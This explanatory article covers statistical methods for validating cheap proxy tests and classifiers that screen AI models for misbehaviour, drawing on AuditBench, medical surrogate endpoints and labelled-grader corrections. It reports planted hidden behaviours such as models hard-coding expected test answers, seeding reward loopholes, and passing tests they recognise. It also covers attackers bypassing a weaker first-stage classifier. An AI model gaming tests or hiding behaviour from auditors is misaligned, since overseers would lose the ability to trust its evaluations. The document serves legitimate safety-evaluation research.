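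Some proxies test only for a skill that the harm would require, not for harmful behaviour itself. For example, developers worried about biological weapons use written biology tests, on which leading models outperform experts. These tests are a rare case in which researchers have compared a cheap proxy with an expensive trial of what it stands in for.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The others could use the internet but not language models.

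Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about three times in four. Judging by the written tests alone, AI would have seemed much more helpful.

But with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the participants with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A later analysis pooled the tasks and estimated that participants with AI were 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. We can fairly conclude that these models did not make novices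 many times more successful, but we can't conclude that they gave no help.

In the transcripts, the models gave participants good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for the cloning task, which may explain why the written scores did not carry over to laboratory work. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, so the trial's results cannot show that a current model is safe. Repeating the trial for each release is hardly practical, because its participants could have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory in total.

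A test of a prerequisite skill is better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one. A model that fails basic written questions about biology is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that answers them all may or may not be. Such a test is a reasonable first stage because most of its errors are false alarms that a later test can correct. It stops being useful once every new model has the skill, because all of them then need the full audit.

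### A cheap filter followed by a stronger test

In two-stage testing, a cheap test clears the cases that look safe and an expensive test examines the rest. The best published figures come from monitors that check users' requests, not from audits of models, but the calculation is similar. Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet by having a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, check its inputs and outputs, which raised running costs by about 25%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper method in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*.

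The researchers trained several classifiers on about 70,000 invented prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. The classifier that needed the least compute was a probe on the model's own activations, and another was a copy of the model with only its last layer retrained. They tested the classifiers on about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 that hired testers had used successfully to attack Anthropic's models. In the two-stage tests, a classifier that needed little compute cleared every prompt that scored below a threshold and sent the others to a classifier as large as the model.

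The average cost of checking a harmless prompt is

cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

where f is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second stage. The researchers leave harmful prompts out of the formula because they are such a small part of real traffic. Anthropic keeps the true costs confidential, so the paper uses illustrative ones, with the probe at 0.1% of the cost of the large classifier and the retrained layer at 4.25%. If 5% of harmless prompts go on to the second stage, the total is 5.1% with the probe and 9.25% with the retrained layer.

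With either of these as the first stage, compute fell more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, which is more relevant to real use than ordinary AUROC. When total compute had to stay below 5%, the probe did best because, according to the formula, it could send on 4.9% of harmless prompts. The retrained layer uses 4.25% by itself, so it could send on only 0.75%.

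Two stages were sometimes slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because a harmless prompt causes a false alarm only if both classifiers flag it. If each wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts and their mistakes are independent, both will flag only 0.25% of them. But harmful prompts must also be flagged by both, and two classifiers that each catch 95% would together catch about 90%. The first stage therefore needs a threshold low enough to flag almost every harmful prompt.

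The attackers in the test did not know about these classifiers. An attacker who did could target the weaker one, because a prompt it clears never reaches the stronger one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore say their classifiers still need testing against people trying to beat them. A developer who audits models in two stages would face the same problem if a model behaved well only when it recognised the proxy as a test.

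### What it costs to test 40 versions

The email company can choose its proxy by considering what the behaviour depends on. Sending an unapproved message is an action that happens in the middle of a longer task, so the company should keep the simulated mailbox and the multi-step tasks. It can save money on grading by checking the record of sent messages. It can also use very few tasks if its auditors have already found situations that often trigger the behaviour.

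In this invented example, the proxy is 11 such tasks and costs $500 per version. The company flags a version if the check finds an unapproved message in any task. A bad version sends an unapproved message in 20% of tasks. A good version never does, but in 2% of its tasks the check wrongly finds one, perhaps because the simulated user's approval was ambiguous. The sensitivity is then 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 0.9, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 0.2.

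Let N be the number of versions, b the share that are bad, s the sensitivity of the proxy and f its false-alarm rate. The proxy flags Nbs bad versions and N(1 − b)f good ones on average. If c is the price of the proxy and C the price of a full audit, the expected cost is

Nc + N[bs + (1 − b)f]C

and the expected number of bad versions that the proxy misses is

Nb(1 − s)

Suppose that 2 of the 40 versions (5%) are bad and a full audit costs $50,000. On average, the proxy flags 1.8 of the bad versions and 7.6 of the 38 good ones, so the company audits 9.4 versions for $470,000. The proxy adds $20,000, bringing the total to $490,000. Auditing all 40 would cost $2 million. The company saves about $1.5 million and misses an average of 0.2 bad versions at the first stage.

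Most of the remaining cost comes from false alarms. The company spends $380,000 on auditing good versions and only $20,000 on the proxy. Halving the false-alarm rate would save $190,000, almost ten times as much as getting the proxy for free, so a company that compares proxies by price alone is likely to choose badly.

The average of 0.2 also doesn't show whether the misses are correlated. If the two bad versions have unrelated faults, the company has a 19% chance of missing at least one. But versions of the same assistant often share a fault, and then the proxy may catch both or neither. In that case, the average is still 0.2, but the company has a 10% chance of missing both.

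These estimates depend on the proxy's sensitivity, which the company has so far only assumed. If it were actually 0.5, the proxy would flag fewer versions, so the expected cost would fall to $450,000, but the expected number of misses would rise from 0.2 to 1.

### When a miss is very costly

Whether the saving is worth the missed bad versions depends on how much harm a bad version would do after release. The next table adds that harm to the cost of testing, assuming that the company releases every version it does not catch and that a full audit always detects a bad one. The table also includes a more cautious proxy with 22 tasks, which costs $1,000 per version and has a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.36. With this proxy, the company audits 15.7 versions on average and misses 0.02 bad ones.

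| Harm from one bad version | No testing | 11 tasks, then audit | 22 tasks, then audit | Audit all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $510,000 | $825,000 | $2 million |
| $1 million | $2 million | $690,000 | $843,000 | $2 million |
| $10 million | $20 million | $2.5 million | $1.0 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $200 million | $20.5 million | $2.8 million | $2 million |

The cheapest choice is different in each row. With the 11-task proxy, auditing everything becomes worthwhile when a miss costs more than about $7.6 million, which is the $1.51 million the proxy saves divided by 0.2 misses. With the 22-task proxy, the threshold is about $59 million. As the harm from a miss grows, it often makes sense to accept more false alarms before giving up on the proxy. But a version that sends unapproved messages only in a situation the tasks don't test will pass 22 tasks as easily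 as 11.

The AuditBench experiments showed that real audits are also far from perfect. Suppose the email company's audit recognises half of bad versions, whether or not the proxy has flagged them. Auditing all 40 versions then misses an average of 1 bad version, and two-stage testing misses 1.1. The company could catch more bad versions by spending some of the savings from two-stage testing on deeper audits. If doubling the budget for each flagged version raised the audit's sensitivity from 50% to 70%, two-stage testing would cost $960,000 and miss an average of 0.74 bad versions, fewer than the $2 million plan of auditing all 40.

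Two-stage testing saves most when bad versions are rare. After a risky change, such as a new reward for finished tasks, the company might expect half of its versions to be bad. The 11-task proxy would then flag 22 of the 40 versions and miss 2 bad ones on average, at a total cost of $1.12 million. If audits were perfect, auditing all 40 would be worthwhile if a miss cost more than $440,000. After such a change, the company should audit a version without waiting for the proxy to flag one.

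A company that trains 40 versions of a model may release only five. It could run the 11-task proxy on all 40 to catch problems during training, then fully audit the five it plans to release, whatever their proxy scores, so that no version is released based on the proxy alone. This would cost $270,000, less than auditing every flagged version.

For some harms no dollar figure makes sense, and the company can set a limit on misses instead. If it accepts m expected misses, the proxy needs a sensitivity of at least

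1 − m/(Nb)

With 2 bad versions expected among the 40 and a limit of 0.01 misses, the proxy's sensitivity must be at least 99.5%. By the rule of three, showing this would require testing the proxy on about 600 bad versions and having it catch every one. Hardly any company could assemble that many, so for harms on that scale, a company should audit every version it intends to release.

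## Checking that a proxy catches the risk it stands for

The email company expects its 11-task proxy to save about $1.5 million a year, but that estimate depends on the proxy catching 90% of bad versions. To check this, the company has to run the proxy on models it already knows are bad, count how many the proxy flags, and find out what the missed ones have in common.

### Paired results on the same models

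The basic evidence for a proxy is a set of models that have been through both the proxy and the full audit. The company's own records include some of these, but if it audits only the versions that the proxy flags, it never discovers a miss, and the proxy seems to catch everything. It could also audit a random sample of the versions that pass. But about 31 of the 40 versions pass in a year, and on average only 0.2 of those are bad, so five extra audits would cost $250,000 and have roughly a 3% chance of including a bad version.

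The company can get bad cases more easily by planting the behaviour, training copies of its assistant to send unapproved messages. It has to confirm that the training worked, or it may blame the proxy for missing a behaviour that isn't there. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each of their AuditBench models in 50 scenarios designed to bring out its planted behaviour, and had a grader score the responses. The company should also include any earlier version that was found to be faulty after release.

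Control models need the same training as the models with planted behaviours, apart from the behaviour itself. A mistake that Sheshadri and colleagues later corrected made some models write the user's next message in about 2,240 of 11,060 transcripts. All but five of those transcripts came from models with the stronger concealment training. A proxy that recognised only this fault would have seemed good at finding hidden behaviours in those models. Control models with the same concealment training but no planted behaviour would have revealed the problem, because the proxy would have flagged them too.

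### Sensitivity at a fixed false-alarm rate

The correlation between proxy scores and audit scores can be high even when the proxy misses the most important case. Suppose the audit ranks the company's 40 versions from safest to most dangerous. The proxy puts them in the same order, except that it places the most dangerous version 20th. The usual formula for rank correlation is

1 − 6 · Σd²/(n³ − n)

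where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The misplaced version has a d of 20, and the 20 versions that move up to make room each have a d of 1, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 420/63,960, or 0.96. But if the company audits the ten versions with the worst proxy scores, it never examines the most dangerous one.

A more useful figure is the share of bad models that the proxy catches at a false-alarm rate the developer can accept. The developer fixes the threshold using control models before running the proxy on the bad models. Adjusting the threshold after seeing which bad models the proxy missed will overstate its sensitivity.

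The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. If the proxy flags 8 of 40 control models, the best estimate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 36%. The company's two-stage testing could then cost anywhere between $280,000 and $790,000 a year.

### How many bad models the test needs

Suppose the proxy flags all ten of the company's planted models. The reasoning behind the rule of three also gives a lower limit on sensitivity. If the proxy catches all of n independent models, the limit at 95% confidence is

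s = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten models, this gives 0.74. If the proxy catches all ten, that shows only that its sensitivity is above 74%, so it might still miss a quarter of bad versions. If it catches nine, the lower limit falls to 61%.

| Sensitivity to demonstrate (95% confidence) | Bad models needed if the proxy catches all | Bad models needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
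| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

To support its figure of 90%, the company needs to test the proxy on 29 planted models without a single miss. At $500 per model, these tests cost $14,500, less than a third of the price of one full audit, though training the models costs extra.

The table assumes that the models are independent, and models that share a behaviour are not. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, each planted in four models. If a proxy caught all 56 and they were independent, its sensitivity would be above 94.8%. If the four models with the same behaviour were always caught or missed together, there would be only 14 real cases, and the limit would be 80.7%. The truth is probably in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

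n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of models per behaviour and r is the correlation between their results. If r is 0.5, the 56 models count as about 22, and the limit is 87%.

For the same reason, the email company would gain little by training 29 copies of its assistant on the same examples of unapproved messages. It should vary the trigger, the kind of message and the training method. The 56 AuditBench models also share a base model, Llama 3.3 70B, so testing a proxy on them gives little evidence of whether it works on other models. Sheshadri and colleagues have released a second set based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, which developers can use to check this.

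### Behaviours that the designers did not use

A proxy usually does best on the cases its designers worked with. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their auditing tools on 12 models, which together covered six of the 14 behaviours. Their published averages cover all 56 models, including those 12. An average over only the 32 models with the other eight behaviours would be a stricter test.

All 12 development models had the weaker concealment training, and tools that read or alter activations had a different effect under the stronger training. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations.

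The email company could have one team plant hidden behaviours in models and a second team, which doesn't know what the behaviours are, write the proxy's tasks. If the second team revises the tasks after seeing which models the proxy missed, the company needs new models to test the revised proxy.

### What a clean result is worth

Once the company has estimates of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, it can calculate how likely a version that passes is to be bad. If b is the share of bad versions, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the chance is

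b(1 − s)/[b(1 − s) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the share of all versions that are bad and pass, and the denominator is the share of all versions that pass. With b at 5%, s at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the fraction is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.76), or 0.65%.

| Sensitivity of the proxy | Chance that a passed version is bad, if 5% of versions are bad | If 50% are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.65% | 11% |
| 0.74 | 1.7% | 25% |
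| 0.5 | 3.2% | 38% |

Before the proxy test, each version had a 5% chance of being bad. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a clean result lowers this only to 3.2%, which hardly justifies skipping an audit if a bad version could do serious harm. The company should plan with the middle row if its only evidence is ten catches out of ten.

Reducing false alarms saves money on audits but makes a clean result only slightly more reliable. If the company cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 5% and kept the sensitivity at 0.9, the chance that a passed version is bad would fall from 0.65% to 0.55%.

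### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. They often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome that is slower or harder to observe. A drug trial might measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes.

The best-known failure of a proxy concerns extra heartbeats. Among people who have survived a heart attack, those with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, but according to *Preliminary report* (1989), nobody knew whether this reduced the risk of death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in patients with at least six extra beats an hour. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers randomly assigned a drug or a placebo only to patients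 whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment worked for everyone in the comparison, as judged by the proxy.

Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, or disturbed heart rhythm, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo, although the drugs were meant to prevent such deaths. Lane and Tinker (2017) mention one possible explanation in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*. The drugs slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract, and a slower signal can more easily circle back and set off another contraction. If so, the drugs suppressed the extra beats but also had a harmful effect that counting those beats could not detect.

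In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion that rules out such cases. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In simplified form, his main condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* gives the original version of this condition, which uses the rate of the outcome over time. The surrogate in CAST, the frequency of extra heartbeats, fails the condition. Patients with fewer extra beats normally have a lower risk of death, but patients who had fewer because of the drug had a higher risk.

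Researchers usually test the criterion in four parts, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* sets out for a multiple sclerosis drug:

- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- It also improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
- After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no statistically significant effect on the true outcome.

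For AI models, the treatment is a change in training, the surrogate is the proxy's result and the true outcome is behaviour after release. Suppose the email company adds training examples in which the assistant asks for approval before sending anything, all set in mailboxes like those in the proxy's tasks. The new version passes the proxy, but with real users it may send as many unapproved messages as before. Another version might pass because it has learned to ask for approval everywhere. The two versions have the same proxy result but different risks, and only their training history distinguishes them, so the proxy fails Prentice's condition.

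The third part of the criterion applies directly to AI, but meeting it is not enough, since extra heartbeats were also correlated with deaths. It is more useful to compare how the proxy's result and the audit's result change after each major change in training. Developers can do this more easily than doctors because they can train two copies of one model, with and without the change, and repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows.

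The fourth part is the hardest to transfer. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the underlying requirement very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes Prentice's criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. The statistical version, by contrast, is too easy to pass, because a small study rarely finds a significant effect of any kind. With five pairs of models, finding no remaining effect of training would mean very little. Developers can use the condition to reject a proxy but not to prove that one is sound. If a change in training clearly improves the proxy's result but worsens the audit's, they should stop relying on the proxy for changes of that kind.

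They should not apply the verdict to cases the test did not cover, either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have wrongly applied CAST's result to patients with quite different heart conditions, whom the trial did not include.

### Correcting a cheap grader with a few expert labels

A proxy with a known error can still be useful if the tester corrects for it. Suppose the email company wants to know how often its assistant falsely claims to have finished a task. A cheap grader labels 10,000 simulated sessions and flags 2,600 of them, or 26%. Expert labels would be more accurate, but the company can afford only 500.

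Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, combines the two. The tester picks the 500 sessions at random, compares the grader's labels with the experts' and subtracts the average difference from the grader's overall rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) · Σ(Ŷ_j − Y_j)

where p̂ is the share of all sessions that the grader flags, m is the number of expert labels, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the grader's and the expert's labels for session j (1 for a false claim, 0 otherwise).

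In this invented example, the experts find 100 false claims in their 500 sessions. The grader catches 95, misses 5 and wrongly flags 35 other sessions, so it flags 130 in all. It therefore overestimates the rate in these sessions by (130 − 100)/500, or 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 26% − 6% = 20%.

The experts' labels alone also give 20%, but with a wider margin of error. The variance of the corrected estimate is

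p̂(1 − p̂)/n + v/m

where n is the number of sessions the grader labelled and v is the variance of the differences, here 0.0764. The 95% interval runs from 17.4% to 22.6%, compared with 16.5% to 23.5% for the expert labels alone. To get the narrower interval without the grader, the company would need about 930 expert labels instead of 500.

Testers can also correct the grader's rate using its sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f:

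θ̂ = (p̂ − f)/(s − f)

Here s is 95/100 and f is 35/400, so the estimate is (0.26 − 0.0875)/(0.95 − 0.0875), which is again 20%. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of whether leading models seek power, uses human-labelled runs to correct its grader in this way. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the corrected estimate can be more precise than human labels alone, but only for some combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The expert labels can come from a different set of sessions if the grader has the same error rates on both sets. This assumption is risky if the labelled sessions come from planted models, whose misbehaviour may be more obvious.

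Neither correction helps much when a behaviour is rare. In the earlier example, 100 responses in a million were true cases but the grader flagged 1,090. A random sample of 500 responses has about a 60% chance of containing no false alarms, in which case the correction is usually zero and the estimate stays about 11 times too high. If the sample contains one false alarm, the correction is 0.2 percentage points, which makes the estimated rate negative. For rare behaviours, experts should read most or all of the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest, then weight each label by the number of responses it represents.

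With few labels, the correction can also do more harm than good. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, prove that it reduces the expected squared error only if the grader's bias is larger than

√(v/m)

In the example, the bias is 6 points. With 500 labels, the threshold is 1.2 points, so the correction is clearly worthwhile. With 20 labels, the threshold is 6.2 points, and the company would do slightly better on average by leaving the estimate uncorrected. This rule is difficult to apply because the company has to estimate the bias from the same few labels, so it may mistake a large bias for a small one and skip a correction it needs.

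*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces a software package that does not report such statistics from fewer than 15 labelled items. The package also uses power tuning, which gives the grader's labels a weight between 0 and 1. A useless grader gets a weight near 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the experts' labels. With enough labels, the tuned estimate is never less precise than one based on the experts' labels alone.

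### The proxymate checks

All of these corrections assume that the labelled cases resemble the rest. Darmon and colleagues at Meta designed their open-source package to test this and other assumptions before it corrects anything. It contains 46 checks at four levels, and the table applies each level to the email company.

| Level | Question for the email company | Remedy if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
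| Representativity (5 checks) | Do the sessions that experts read resemble ordinary sessions? | Reweight them, or label more |
| Unit (27 checks) | Does the grader agree with the experts on individual sessions? | Recalibrate the grader, or replace it |
| Estimate (8 checks) | Does the grader give the same overall rate as the experts? | Prediction-powered inference |
| Domain (6 checks) | Does the relationship hold from one version of the assistant to the next? | Adjust using past versions, or widen the interval |

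Some faults can't be fixed statistically. If a grader gives harmless sessions higher scores than harmful ones, the company needs a better grader, because rescaling the scores doesn't change their order and therefore doesn't change the AUROC.

One of Meta's own cases shows why the order of the checks matters. The company wanted to estimate how many accounts on a messaging platform were involved in scams, and it had expert labels for about 42,000 of more than a million accounts. The labels came from a review queue, which contained far too many accounts that someone or something had already flagged. Among the labelled accounts, 31.9% were scams. After the researchers reweighted the labels to match the whole platform, the estimate was 3.0%. (Meta altered the published figures slightly for confidentiality but says that this doesn't affect the conclusions.)

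The proxies also looked much worse after reweighting. One of the three candidates had agreed strongly with the experts on the labelled accounts, but its sensitivity on the reweighted sample was 17.3%. The other two, both language models, reached 31.6% and 30.1%. Prediction-powered inference lowered the first candidate's estimate from 13.9% to 10.7%, which was still more than three times the reweighted figure. The method corrects the proxy using the labelled accounts, and those were unrepresentative. Meta rejected all three proxies.

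Even the 3.0% is uncertain, because a few accounts had very large weights. The standard measure of this is the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²

where w is the weight of each label. Suppose that 99 labels have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99. The effective sample size is 198²/9,900, or about 4, so the tester has 100 labels but little more information than 4 would provide.

AI developers can easily repeat the mistake with the review queue. If the email company's experts read only sessions that an auditor found suspicious, the company will measure the grader's sensitivity to suspicious-looking cases but not to the innocent-looking ones, which a proxy is most likely to miss.

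Meta also describes a proxy that it decided to use. It took more than 60 days to observe whether customers had failed to pay, but a model could predict this immediately. The predictions were poor for individual customers. But across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, the predicted effect of a change explained 82% of the variation in its real effect, and the two had the same sign in 23 comparisons. Meta now uses the prediction to decide whether a change helps or harms, but not to measure by how much. CAST's surrogate lacked this kind of evidence about the effects of changes. The predicted direction was still wrong in 4 of the 27 comparisons, which might be acceptable for payments but not for a model that could do serious damage.

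Few developers have 27 comparisons. Darmon and colleagues consider the domain checks unreliable with fewer than five past cases, but found that the basic estimates are usually stable with ten or more. The hardest part was matching proxy results to audit results, because nobody had recorded the proxy result at the time or the two were stored in separate systems. A developer who expects to rely on a proxy next year should start running it alongside every audit now.

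### Tools that looked good by themselves

The AuditBench project used its own proxies, which failed in informative ways. Running the full investigator for every small change to a tool would have cost too much, so Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool on a fixed set of inputs and applied two quick tests to its output. In the single-turn test, a language model reads all the output at once and makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the strong-evidence test, a classifier that is told the behaviour judges whether each piece of output reveals it or at least points to the right area. A tool passes this test for a given model if at least 10% of its output does either.

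Some tools that produced good evidence in these tests did not help the investigator. The researchers call this a tool-to-agent gap and found three causes for it.

One problem is that the investigator used good tools poorly. Text completion with generated prompts reliably revealed certain behaviours in models trained on documents, but the investigator identified them in only about 15% of runs when it had to write the text itself.

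Misleading output was another cause. One tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The investigator succeeded 22.3% of the time with this tool, compared with 35.5% with chat alone.

In other cases, the investigator had the right evidence but did not draw the right conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features with short descriptions, found features related to the format of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for cheating. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators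 mistook it for sycophancy.

The strong-evidence test could not have predicted this last kind of failure, because its classifier is given the hidden behaviour in advance, and recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out an unknown one. The test is still useful for rejecting tools, since a tool that produces no evidence is unlikely to help. Good evidence did sometimes lead to success. For one model hostile to AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16.

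### A cheap judge that saved no money

In a separate experiment, a researcher added a specialist judge to the AuditBench investigator, hoping to make audits cheaper. The researcher trained Gemma 2 2B, a very small Google model, to score how misaligned a response was, using 413 examples based on four of the AuditBench behaviours. On new transcripts, the judge predicted whether a behaviour had appeared, with an AUROC of 0.77. That is moderate, but it seemed good enough for deciding where to look.

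The investigator, this time a Claude Sonnet model, used the judge in every run, about six or seven times on average. But it first did so about a quarter of the way through the investigation, and in 98% of cases it scored a response it had just obtained while testing its own idea. It was using the judge to confirm its suspicions rather than to find new ones. When the researcher told it to use the judge early, it made more than twice as many calls, the investigations became longer and the cost per audit rose by about 17%.

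In a small trial with this instruction, the success rate rose from 48% to 60%, a difference that chance could explain. The difference disappeared when the researcher ran about 25 audits for each of several behaviours. The judge clearly helped the investigator identify one behaviour, planting loopholes in the reward functions that developers use in training, and clearly made it worse at identifying another, the secret preference for Russia's interests. Both were among the four behaviours used to train the judge. Without the judge, the investigator had usually failed to identify the first but had done well on the second, where the judge seemed to draw it away from the right answer.

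The researcher concluded that the judge helps only with behaviours from its training and only when the investigator is struggling. This is plausible but rests on little evidence. Part of the evidence comes from two behaviours where the investigator alone succeeded about a third of the time. With the judge, success rose by 16 points for the behaviour in the training set and fell by 16 points for the one outside it. Even with 25 runs on each side of the comparison, chance could easily produce a 16-point gap.

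The expected saving was unlikely. The investigator model accounted for 97% to 99% of the cost of an audit and the judge for at most 0.02%, so the judge could save money only by shortening the investigation. A developer can check such a claim by comparing complete audits with and without the new tool, counting both successes and total cost. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 32% to 48% with 80% probability takes about 140 audits with the tool and 140 without it. At the 50 cents per audit that the researcher paid, that is about $140 per behaviour.

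## How a proxy loses its value, and when to check it again

Suppose the email company has run its proxy on 29 planted models and caught every one. The result holds for the assistant, tasks and training methods that the company used at the time. If any of these changes, the proxy may catch far fewer bad versions without any obvious change in its scores. This can happen when the company trains against the proxy, or when the assistant runs in a different set-up, recognises the test, or develops a fault that the proxy does not measure.

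### Discarding failures and training against the test

When a version fails the proxy, the company can discard it and train another, or keep training the same version until it passes. An eventual pass means much less in the second case.

MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers) that passing a test is stronger evidence of alignment when the developer discards models that fail than when it penalises failure during training. Suppose that 90 of every 100 models a developer trains are misaligned, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Then 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. A developer who discards every failure and starts again with a different training idea gets this 50%. If the developer instead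 trains the model against the test, MacDermott expects the chance to be about 10%, as if there were no test. The argument assumes, without proof, that a tiny change to the weights is enough to make a misaligned model pass, and that training will probably find that change before it makes the model aligned.

MacDermott compares two people who each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can. Bob puts the sentence on a poster in advance, so anyone can look up the translation. His winner is therefore no more likely to speak French than any other passer-by.

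The result for discarding follows from the arithmetic. Let q be the chance that a version passes the proxy and, as before, b the share of bad versions and s the proxy's sensitivity. The chance that the kth version is the first to pass and is also bad is (1 − q)^(k−1) · b(1 − s). Adding this up over all k gives

b(1 − s)/q

which is the figure calculated earlier for a single version that passes. For the company it is still 0.65%, however many versions it has to discard. Training against the proxy changes s itself. If the company trained on the proxy's tasks until the sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and the false-alarm rate from 0.2 to 0.02, 4.6% of the versions that pass would be bad, compared with 5% of all versions.

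The proof requires the versions to be independent. A reader objects to MacDermott that training ideas probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may be easy or hard in general. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of a developer's ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. A model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance, and one that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. MacDermott accepts the point and replies that testing helps when some ideas work and others do not. Versions of one assistant share most of their training, so the email company should count earlier failures as evidence against the version that finally passes.

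### When training on a proxy is worth it

Another reader replies that training on a proxy may also produce more good models, which could make up for the damage to the test. In terms of odds,

odds of good after a pass = odds of good before × P(pass | good)/P(pass | bad)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and passing the test multiplies them by 9, which gives even odds, or a 50% chance. Suppose that training on the test makes it useless but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer is then better off than if it had discarded the models that failed. If the share rises only to 30%, the developer is worse off. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training against proxies for desired behaviour can help produce it. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.) Ordinary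 safety training relies on this too, since examples of an assistant asking for approval are only a proxy for how it should behave in every mailbox.

I find the replies convincing as far as they go, but they leave the developer with a practical problem.

A test used in training can no longer measure whether the share of good models has risen, so the developer needs one set of tasks for training and another used only for measurement. The two sets have to differ in more than wording, or a model that learns to pass one will also pass the other. To check this, the developer could train some of its models with planted hidden behaviours to pass the first set, then count how many the second set still catches. If the second set's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, it shares a weakness with the first.

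Test material can also reach a model unintentionally. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) notes that developers may turn misbehaviour caught in deployment into new tests and then improve their models against those tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models scored as safer after fine-tuning on invented documents about how evaluations work, although the models never mentioned being tested. A detailed public description of a proxy could have the same effect on later models.

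The clearest warning is a proxy score that improves while the results of full audits, or of tasks kept out of training, do not. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of such gaps and relate them to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They use an existing list of four ways this can happen:

- Regressional: the version with the best score was partly lucky.
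- Extremal: the proxy tracks the risk over the usual range of scores but not at the top.
- Causal: a change improves the score without affecting the risk.
- Adversarial: someone, or the model itself, exploits the proxy.

Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone does not identify its cause. Different causes need different remedies. For example, fresh tasks of the same kind will expose a lucky score but not a version that has learned to recognise that kind of task.

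### When the set-up changes the score

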